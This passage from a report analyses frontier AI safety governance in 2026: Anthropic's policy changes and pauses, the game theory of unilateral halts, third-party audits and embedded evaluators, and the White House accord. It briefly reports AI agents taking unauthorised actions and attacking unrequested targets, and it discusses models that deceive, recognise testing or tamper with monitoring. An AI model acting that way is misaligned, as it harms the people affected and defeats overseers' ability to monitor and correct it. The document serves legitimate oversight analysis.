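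GovAI supported the change with reservations. Even a promise that a company will probably break puts pressure on the company to keep it, because journalists and politicians can point to the breach. GovAI expected a much weaker public reaction if a company instead admitted an unacceptable risk in a Risk Report and justified going ahead. It also worried that other companies, many of which had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own without publishing more in return.

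Some of what Anthropic gave up had little to do with competition. GovAI suggested that the company could have promised minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals, or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. Neither promise would have reduced its lead much.

Anthropic also changed the policy in advance. It concedes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses for safety while others continue without strong mitigations, "has not yet arisen". One reason to prepare early is that a company that rewrote its rules on the day they applied would look worse. But Anthropic withdrew the promise before testing whether competitors would respond as it feared.

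Anthropic stays near the frontier partly so that competitors will copy its safety practices, a strategy it calls a "race to the top". In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argued that this also makes competitors race towards superintelligence. If the practices they copy are inadequate, as he believes, the safety benefit does not justify the race. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that a statement criticising the risks Anthropic takes, signed by more than 1,000 people, including Nobel laureates, appeared the day before the company's share offering in November.

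Any company can use this argument, which is its most awkward feature. Suppose two developers each add 2 percentage points to the yearly chance of catastrophe. Each thinks it is the careful one and that the other would become much more dangerous if left alone at the frontier. Both continue, so the total stays at 4 points, although each would prefer that both stopped. This can happen without either company being dishonest or greedy. It supports a rule that binds both, as Anthropic itself concludes, more than it supports trusting either company's opinion of which one is careful.

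### When a lone halt lowers the total

Whether a halt increases total risk depends on how much more dangerous a competitor becomes in response. Suppose a careful developer adds 1 point of yearly risk and a careless one adds 3. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, the total falls from 4 points to 3. The halt increases total risk only if it causes the careless developer's risk to rise by more than 1 point, or more than a third.

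The break-even point moves with the careful developer's own risk:

| Risk from the company that might stop | Risk from its competitor | Total if neither stops | Rise in the competitor's risk that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 3 points | 3.1 points | 0.1 points, or about 3% |
| 1 point | 3 points | 4 points | 1 point, or about 33% |
| 5 points | 3 points | 8 points | 5 points, or about 167% |

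A company whose models are nearly harmless achieves little by stopping, so even a small response from its rivals could cancel the benefit. If its models are very dangerous, stopping is the better choice unless it would make a rival far more dangerous. Anthropic's old promise to halt applied only when it could not keep its own risk acceptable, so the collective-action argument is weakest in the cases the promise was meant for, unless the rival's models are much more dangerous still.

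RogerDearnaley gave a different version of the calculation in a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). Stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds the most advanced AI first, and only about 60% when anyone else does.

That follows if Anthropic would certainly win by carrying on and if everyone else would certainly continue after it stopped. Let *w* be the chance that Anthropic gets there first if it carries on, and *s* the chance that its halt leads everyone to stop, which the sum will treat as completely safe. Stopping is then the better choice when

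0.6 + 0.4*s* > 0.6 + 0.2*w*, which means *s* > *w*/2.

If Anthropic is certain to win the race, halting is worthwhile only if it has more than a 50% chance of stopping everyone. That threshold falls to 25% if Anthropic has only a 50% chance of winning. Few people today would put the chance of stopping everyone even that high, but the case for continuing weakens as the race gets closer, because Anthropic may compete and still lose.

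### How competitors might respond

No good measurement exists of how competitors respond when a company halts. The pauses so far have lasted weeks, but the argument concerns a halt long enough for a company to lose its competitive position.

Some evidence indicates that competitors copy safety measures. By Anthropic's account, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months of its first policy, and some companies later built similar classifiers against biological weapons. GovAI counted 11 other companies with such frameworks. Anthropic's policy was not the only influence, because the British government was asking developers for safety policies at the same time. A halt would also require a company to give up far more than a framework does, so competitors that adopted frameworks might not copy a halt.

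Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), described another way for good practices to spread in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He wrote that those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations. Mowshowitz liked the effect but wondered whether some candidates name the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. The account also comes from Amodei himself, whose strategy depends on the effect.

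A halt by a leader could also slow its competitors. Amodei admits that being ahead "accelerates the field". Other companies learn what is possible from the leader's products, and can train their own models on its outputs. If the leader releases nothing new, they have less to copy. In the first sum, the careless developer's risk might then fall from 3 points to 2.5, and the halt would remove more risk than the company's own share.

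Both effects could be real at different times. In a halt of a few weeks, hardly any customers or researchers will change companies, so a competitor's risk seems unlikely to rise by a third. After two years of halting, a company that had trained nothing new might have lost most of its business, and Anthropic's fear would be much more plausible. The argument is fairly good against an indefinite halt by one company but poor against a short delay to finish a safeguard.

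OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI disclosed its pause first. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, wrote that Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July. In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions. The pauses show that a leading developer can interrupt training for several weeks without losing its leading position, but not that one company will stop because another has, since both were reacting to trouble with their agents.

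### Amodei's September essay

In September, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the whole industry had to slow down, for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, in the incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents had attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned and more capable swarm could take over much of the internet.

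He distinguished pacing from halting. Under pacing, companies would keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard them, and outsiders would confirm that they had. In the first of his three steps, outside evaluators would work inside each company. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step, the one it could take alone.

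Amodei thought that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. Current models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can now study these behaviors. He believed that even an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

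A delay can reduce risk permanently if researchers learn enough during it, even if every model eventually arrives. In the two-developer calculation, a careful company that shared what it learned could lower its competitor's 3 points as well as its own. The benefit depends on what the company does with the time, which outsiders would have to check.

### What Anthropic paused in November

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposed federal legislation and disclosed several steps that Anthropic had taken or planned. News reports tended to merge them, but they cover different things:

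| Step | What it covers | How long | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause in general release | New frontier models | Until the classifiers that block misuse are good enough | To bring the classifiers up to the standard that Anthropic believes more capable models need |
| Limited use by staff | One frontier model | While testing continued | To strengthen monitoring and controls |
| Delay in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training | Anthropic's next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment |
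| Waiting period, as an experiment | Each new model that advances the frontier | 14 days after training | To keep the model out of research on stronger successors for that time |

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) applied the six-week delay to the release, but in the passage of the essay that StanislavKrym reproduced, the six weeks apply to pretraining. The pause in releases has no fixed end and depends on the classifiers. Amodei described the models only in general terms, so outsiders cannot tell how many launches Anthropic postponed or how capable those models are.

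Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports Amodei's statement that the pretraining delay, unlike the summer pause, did not follow from an incident or a credible concern about one. Anthropic could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (quoted in CyberScoop). Only Anthropic can judge whether it has met this condition for restarting, and it did not specify what classifier test score or level of security for the weights would be satisfactory.

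Some readers doubted that Anthropic gave up anything by delaying. In the discussion of StanislavKrym's post, a commenter called Archimedes asked whether the company had just finished pretraining one generation of models and would have used the next weeks and its computing power for later stages of training anyway. Another commenter, Jacob Young, replied that such a public deception would be egregious and that someone inside would probably expose it. Readers of the essay can't settle the question, though the evaluators now working at the company might.

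Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on news of the pause, less than two weeks after they began trading. One day's share price is weak evidence of why investors bought, but it counts a little against the idea that any unilateral delay must be commercially ruinous.

### Whether the policy required it

Amodei presented all of these steps as voluntary, and the written policy supports him. On 10 November Anthropic had announced that it met the threshold for automated research because of the future models it expected. It could therefore be about to develop a "highly capable" model, which would meet the first half of the condition for Appendix A's first promise. But the second half requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, and Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few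 months apart. The second promise applies only if there is strong evidence that all such competitors have strong safety measures. Amodei's call for laws to make them take more care suggests he doesn't think they do. The third promise never requires a delay.

The policy's unconditional commitments probably did not require the release pause either. Anthropic must keep its classifiers against biological and chemical weapons at least as robust as its first constitutional classifiers. The improvement Amodei described was to a higher standard, suited to more capable models, and Anthropic could fall short of that standard while still meeting its commitment.

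Anthropic most likely did more than its policy required, using the freedom to pause that it had written into the policy in April. Zinner noted that the company wrote in its prospectus that it was still "evaluating the implications" of having met the research threshold, so it may still decide that meeting the threshold brings other duties.

This result is awkward for both sides of the argument about version 3.0. Critics feared that Anthropic would not stop without a binding promise, but within a year it had delayed both training and releases. It did so alone, after arguing that it could not commit to acting alone. But Anthropic is equally free to restart. Outsiders can now ask only whether Anthropic is satisfied, whereas under the old policy they could have asked whether it had put the required safeguards in place.

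### OpenAI's position and the problem of China

OpenAI has also come out in favour of limits, and it paused some training before Anthropic did. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed common limits that resemble Amodei's second step, because the leading companies would all stop at the same line. Both companies say they would slow down with the others, which is a better position than if both denied the need. But until they agree on the line and a way to check compliance, either can carry on without breaking its word.

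Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development as a whole "both infeasible and undesirable". In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Ortutay (2026) quotes his reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and he believes that companies can build it safely. If Anthropic ever came to believe that they couldn't, he added, "we would stop". In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models, whereas Amodei's statement applies only if the company decides that AI can't be built safely at all.

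The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, replied the next day. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but thought that slowing down in the United States would not be enough. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress, far longer than the American lead over China.

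Amodei's own figures partly support this. He estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he wanted an extra year or two for safety research. If only American companies slowed down by that much, they would lose their lead before the time was up. He proposes holding China back with export controls while seeking an agreement with it. The controls might lengthen the lead, and Chinese developers might also slow down if they had fewer new American models to copy. Neither effect is certain enough to count on for two years.

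Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. To that extent he accepts the collective-action argument. But he wants to stop first because stopping might make an agreement possible, whereas Amodei wants to continue development while governments look for one.

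Lifland also estimated how much time Anthropic's measures would gain. In the group's model, the six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, so a training run that starts six weeks late can use what researchers discovered in the meantime and make up most of the lost time.

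The 14-day waiting period could do more, despite looking less dramatic, because it repeats with every important model. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid acceleration, Lifland expected it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei proposed that the law require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days. If that wait applied to every improvement from January 2027, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. These estimated delays are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

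These figures measure only how long a step delays dangerous AI, which was not the main purpose of the pretraining delay. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the delay could be worthwhile even if it puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

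## Outside review of companies' risk assessments

Anthropic's staff can see how the company uses its six-week delay, but everyone else has to rely on the company's account unless an outside reviewer checks it. The reviewer needs records, such as logs of the company's computer activity, to confirm that pretraining stopped. The reviewer also needs unredacted evidence, and enough expertise to disagree with the company's own experts, to judge whether the risk is low enough to start again. The company has to let someone attack its new security to find out whether it works.

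A company can pass one kind of outside check and fail the others. For example, its executives may approve a risk assessment on time, with every required attachment, that is still wrong. Groups that score companies from public documents can confirm that an assessment exists, but they can't see the company's records or the evidence it withheld.

### Checking a company against its own policy

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) examines how an outsider could check whether a company follows its own safety framework. The paper distinguishes this kind of compliance review from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework and the company's use of it are good enough to control the risk. By May 2025, Anthropic and G42 had promised to commission compliance reviews.

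A reviewer first has to turn a vague promise into specific measures they can check. In an example from Homewood and colleagues, a company promises to keep its safety case accurate after releasing a model. The reviewer would check whether two named employees monitor the safety case and meet after each release, and whether the company revisits its threat model every quarter. Accountants call such measures controls and test a random sample of them.

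If staff skip a required approval in 3% of cases, a reviewer who reads 30 randomly chosen records has a 60% chance of finding at least one lapse. Reading 100 raises the chance to 95%. Both figures assume that the company supplies a complete list of cases to sample from.

The evidence can come from organisation charts and board minutes, from internal reports, from interviews and watching people work, or from system logs and the models themselves. Each source in that list gives more reliable findings than the one before but requires the company to share more secrets. No type of reviewer is good at everything. When the paper appeared, specialist evaluators such as METR knew AI well but had no experience of compliance reviews, while the large accounting firms had plenty of that experience but knew little about frontier AI. A team drawn from both groups could cover both areas.

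A company could truthfully advertise either the cheapest or the comprehensive version of Homewood and colleagues' review as independent. In the cheapest, an accounting firm only reads high-level documents and compares them with the framework as written. The company then announces that a review took place, and delays nothing whatever the result. In the comprehensive version, accountants and AI specialists use all the types of evidence every year, and the company publishes a summary and postpones certain actions until it complies in key areas.

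### How hard the auditor looks

A scale of assurance would let readers tell a thin review from a thorough one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, proposed four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; tests of one system and a few private documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policy and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems |
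| 2, moderate | Months; internal records, staff interviews and deeper access to several systems | Negligence; selective reporting of test results | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs |
| 3, high | Several years; all models, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring |
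| 4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams, hardware checks and surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of |

At levels 1 and 2, auditors largely assume that the company isn't trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might become feasible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon. Level 4 would matter most for agreements between rival countries, such as the one Amodei hopes democracies can reach with China, because neither side could assume the other was honest.

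By one very loose estimate, a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels might cost several million dollars a year. These sums might strain a start-up, but they are small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

The paper also warns that an accurate audit of one system can give a misleading picture of the whole company. A company may run dozens of versions of a model, including some for particular customers or its own staff, and auditors will tend to examine the best-known one. An audit of Claude's public product in early 2026 could have found the biological classifiers working perfectly while Anthropic's contractors used Claude without them. The paper therefore recommends that auditors assess the whole company and that their findings lapse when the systems change.

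### What Anthropic's policy requires

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy provides for a procedural review and a more substantive external review. For the procedural review, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to assess whether it kept the policy's main procedural commitments. This review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", so the reviewer might confirm that a Risk Report reached the board promptly without judging whether the risk was low.

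When a Risk Report undergoes external review, Anthropic sends it to the reviewer within a week of submitting it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and asks the reviewer for public comments within 30 days. The reviewer assesses whether the report contains enough information, whether its reasoning is sound and how Anthropic could reduce the risk. Anthropic may withhold part of the report from the reviewer only because of legal constraints. The public version may also omit trade secrets, private information about individuals, and details that could help someone cause harm.

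The reviewer also comments on those omissions without revealing the hidden material, and states whether any of it bears on a disagreement with Anthropic. The provision is clever because readers who can't see a passage at least learn whether it matters.

Anthropic must obtain an external review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted", meaning that an outside researcher could not properly assess the conclusions from the public version. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can each declare a report significantly redacted. At least 200 employees see the full version and can object if the public one leaves out too much. But Anthropic decides whether a model is highly capable.

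The trust can also request a review of any Risk Report, or part of one, in public or private. Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report and thought it should next time. METR reviewed the section on automated research anyway.

Anthropic's reviewers must know how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead, and must have reasons to be candid. Anthropic consults its board about the choice of reviewer and needs the trust's approval. The reviewing organisation, the people doing the review and their managers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Those people and their managers also may not be related to, living with or romantically involved with anyone at the company. These minimum rules don't mention people who recently worked at Anthropic or hope to work there next. Brundage and colleagues would require a cooling-off period between working for a company and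 reviewing it, in either order.

A critical outside review does not stop a release. Anthropic wants reviewers' judgements to "carry significant weight" with the public and its employees, but those judgements may come after the company has decided on the release. Anthropic is trying to have the outside review take place before its board's review, and may later require this.

### METR's review of the February report

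METR's review of the automated-research section shows what an outsider with fairly good access can contribute. METR agreed with the report that the risk of a catastrophe was very low, but did "not think the report adequately supports its conclusion."

The most important question in the staff survey was whether Claude Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Sixteen people who all thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answers as sixteen who thought it was 1%.

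Five of the 16 participants initially chose a higher answer. Anthropic asked those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR thought that questioning only the people who had given worrying answers could bias the result, though it saw no sign that Anthropic had pressed them hard. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it was one of the main inputs on "ruling out or in" the next safety level, which METR thought might make them somewhat more likely to rule it out.

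A reader of the public report could not have found most of this. Anthropic had given a small METR team a private supplement with the survey questions, an internal review of the report and some results from its monitoring for faster progress. METR could also draw on its earlier review of the sabotage report for Opus 4.6. For that review, it had seen five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR still depended on Anthropic's honesty in places. For example, it received only summaries of the conversations with the five employees.

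METR wrote two versions of its review. One judged the report as it stood on 27 April, and the other judged it with two corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would disclose that one of the five survey respondents had never directly answered the key question, and it would add the word "modest" to its description of the improved tools. These changes would make the report's description of the survey accurate, but they would not make the survey better evidence. METR reached the same verdict in both versions.

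Most of the evidence that persuaded METR the risk was very low emerged after the model's release, so Anthropic could not have had it when deciding to release the model. METR's review therefore supports the conclusion that the risk was very low more strongly than it supports Anthropic's decision.

The review took over seven weeks, from 6 March to 27 April. By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report's claim nor the review covered.

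Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review and to veto its publication. It redacted nothing, but a veto can make a reviewer cautious even if the company never uses it. One safeguard was that METR could tell the public throughout that a review was under way, so people would have noticed if it was never published. In future, METR wants companies to be able to redact reviews but not veto them.

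### What other companies allow

METR got better terms on publication in another project. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and read their chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The report covered the danger that AI agents might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that build them. METR gave each company a private report. The companies could approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public version but "had no editorial control", according to METR's summary.

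This was a single exercise, and the companies' written commitments are narrower. Homewood and colleagues noted that OpenAI's framework commits it to outside audits of its security controls. At Google DeepMind, an internal body decides whether a safety case is good enough. A company can cooperate with METR one year and decline the next without breaking its framework.

Outside testers also often got access only to the finished model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons why this isn't enough. A model can do serious damage inside the company long before its release, for instance by tampering with the training of its successor. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. Finally, the model may recognise that it is being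 tested. Apollo, which specialises in AI systems that deceive their developers, pointed out that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Amodei promised such access in September 2026 as the first step of his plan to pace the industry, and on 15 October Anthropic began giving it to a team from METR. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it wants evaluators to understand its systems as well as it does. It is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consulting firm Accenture, and has had early discussions with Hugging Face.

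Anthropic gave six METR employees company computers and a place to work. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk team, and that the company cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. These terms are clearly better than those of the February review, though Anthropic can still require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026).

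Six evaluators cannot watch everything at a company whose agents hold millions of conversations, so they must choose what to examine. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) suggests starting from the company's own safety claims and trying to verify or disprove each one. This suits a company that publishes safety cases, because the evaluators can go straight to the claim the argument depends on most. It is less suited to dangers the company has overlooked, such as the contractor platforms, because the company makes no claims about them.

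Apollo also warned that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators have too few resources or their findings have little influence on decisions. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes the same point in its title.

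OpenAI's version is weaker so far. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but judged the agreements to fall short of Altman's pledge. He noted that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord, which asks for less, and did not mention the pledge. He hoped the first phase would lead to fuller access.

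### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

President Trump and the heads of six companies agreed the accord at the end of September 2026. It is also called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, summarised its contents, and together with the deadlines set in December they give four points:

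- Each company adopts internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment.
- It gives an internal team enough authority to oversee the models and prevent them from hacking other systems.
- It has independent outsiders audit or evaluate its work.
- A committee of independent board members reviews reports on the company's progress.

The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which the December announcement lists as SpaceX. No Chinese or European developer signed, and neither did Microsoft or Amazon, although those two companies accepted the White House commitments of 2023 and signed at Seoul.

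Trump called the agreement "morally binding", but Duball reported that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. The administration did create an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. Ruberry (2026), in *Trump unveils AI task force*, reported that the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it.

On 3 December the task force and the six companies agreed dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, listed:

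| Deadline | What each company does |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Forms an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hires an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announces a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Has minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aims to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

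Anyone can check on 1 January whether a company has announced an auditor, which makes these promises firmer than most of the Seoul text. But the accord is still nonbinding, as Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) noted, and Stan pointed out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, hold one board meeting in January and meet every deadline before the auditor had found anything.

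None of the four points ties the strength of a safeguard to the level of risk. The accord could still help with proportionate mitigation if auditors examined whether each company's safeguards match the dangers of its models, but it doesn't require them to.

### Who audits, who pays and against what standard

The companies have to hire their auditors a month before their minimum internal standards are due. Financial auditors check accounts against rules that the company did not write. Apart from any statutory audit duty, an AI auditor may have only the company's own policy to check against, so a company with a vague policy can pass more easily than one with a strict policy. The auditors could instead use industry best practice, as HSE's inspectors do, but somebody would first have to decide what that is.

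It is also unclear who qualifies as an auditor. When Anthropic announced its work with METR, it treated the accord as covering "independent external auditors or evaluators", which could include a research nonprofit, an accounting firm or a consultancy. METR and Accenture together resemble the combined teams that Homewood and colleagues proposed, in which one organisation is strong on AI and the other on managing risk in large organisations. But Homewood and colleagues also warn companies against choosing a reviewer that sells them other services, because it may go easy on a valued client.

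Payment creates a similar problem even for an honest reviewer. Anthropic's policy rules out reviewers who depend entirely on AI companies for their revenue and reputation, but not reviewers whom Anthropic pays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of risk assessments are sound. A strict auditor approves 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the bad ones, so an approved assessment has a 95% chance of being sound. An auditor who wants next year's contract approves 98% of the sound ones and 70% of the bad ones, so approval raises the chance that an assessment is sound only from 80% to 85%.

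Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on alternatives to companies paying their own auditors, and at level 3 they would ban the practice. For example, the six signatories could each pay $1 million a year into a common fund, and an independent body could assign the auditors and pay them from it. They also want an accreditation scheme and an organisation that audits the auditors, similar to the American board that oversees the auditors of listed companies. Without such an organisation, the six companies could each hire a different auditor and get opinions that nobody can compare.

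Few evaluators are suitable. METR works inside Anthropic and is one of OpenAI's four assessors. This lets it compare the two companies, but each may worry that its secrets will reach the other. METR also has a reason to stay on good terms with both, since either could stop inviting it. Its criticism of the February report suggests that this incentive has not silenced it.

### The case for secrecy and the reviewers' answer

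Anthropic withholds some evidence because it would help malicious actors, and some because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training methods. Both reasons are reasonable, since a full description of how a classifier fails would show attackers how to get past it, and a rival could copy an efficient training method.

Reviewers can leak secrets as well. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They add that employees may say less in front of an outsider because they fear retaliation or a bad finding that could lower the company's value. The second motive is stronger at Anthropic now that the public can trade its shares.

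The reviewers argue that a company can share evidence with some outsiders without making it public. Banks and defence contractors already show auditors highly sensitive material. An AI company can have auditors work in its offices on monitored computers, log every file they open, and divide the work so that no one person sees everything. Researchers have also tested secure hardware that lets an evaluator examine a model without either side seeing the other's secrets, though only on small systems that were not in real use.

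An outside review with heavy redactions protects the company better than it informs the public. Anthropic redacted so much of the key evidence in METR's October assessment that readers could not check METR's conclusion and had to trust METR instead of Anthropic. That is still an improvement, because METR does not profit from releasing the models, but it makes METR's independence more important.

Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do when a client withholds its books. For example, under this rule an auditor could not confirm that a company had no hidden training runs if the company kept its computing records secret.

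## How far companies have kept their commitments

Few outsiders have an auditor's access, so most have to judge companies by what they publish. This evidence is easy to misread, because a company can fully follow a framework that promises very little or ignore an excellent one. Whether a framework exists, whether it is any good and whether the company follows it each need separate evidence.

### Who has published a framework

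The Seoul commitments gave signatories until the French summit in February 2025 to publish a safety framework, which makes this the easiest promise to check. By METR's count, 12 of the 20 signatories have published one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists them: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI.

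They also name six signatories that failed to publish: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, and all three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu). IBM and Samsung are on neither list. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a regular scorecard from a non-profit that works on large-scale risks, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no public framework in June 2026. Failing to publish breaks the commitment even if a signatory has no frontier model, though it is less dangerous in that case because the company would have little to put in a framework.

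DeepSeek and Alibaba have no framework either, but they never signed the commitments. Chinese law requires AI providers to remove unlawful content and report it to the authorities, but the Future of Life Institute notes that this duty is not directly tied to catastrophic risks. Mistral has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires companies to give the EU's AI Office a framework, so regulators may have a document that the public can't see.

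According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), more than half of the companies' frameworks appeared in 2025, so they came out in the last weeks before the summit or after it. xAI had only a draft in February 2025 and published the final version in August.

### How good the frameworks are

Working at the non-profit SaferAI, Stelling and her co-authors compared the twelve frameworks with risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They used 65 weighted criteria in four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. A framework got 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

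The Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, only one of which is safety frameworks. The experts could weight the indicators as they liked, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Framework grade (Future of Life Institute) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
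| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| G42 | 24% | – | – |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| Microsoft | 18% | – | – |
| Amazon | 18% | – | – |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |
| NVIDIA | 16% | – | – |
| Magic | 11% | – | – |
| Naver | 10% | – | – |
| Cohere | 8% | – | – |
| Z.ai | No framework | D- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | No framework | D- | D- |
| DeepSeek | No framework | F | F |
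| Mistral | No framework | F | F |

The percentages look very low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. A fairer comparison is their "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it copied the best provision among the twelve companies on each criterion. If one company scores 80% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scores 0% and 60%, they average 40% and 30%, but the ceiling is 70%. The ceiling for the real frameworks is 54%, three times the median of 18%.

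The gap between the ceiling and the median is widest in governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%. Companies could close much of this gap by copying each other. For example, only G42 has a dedicated risk committee of managers, and only Anthropic describes in detail an executive responsible for its framework. In risk analysis, even the ceiling is only 39%, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to do it well.

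There are reasons to discount the ceiling a little. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision comes from outside the five leading developers, and a company with weaker models may find it easy to promise things it will never have to do. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. It also checks whether a framework describes a process, not whether the process would work, so a capability threshold set far too high could score as well as a sensible one.

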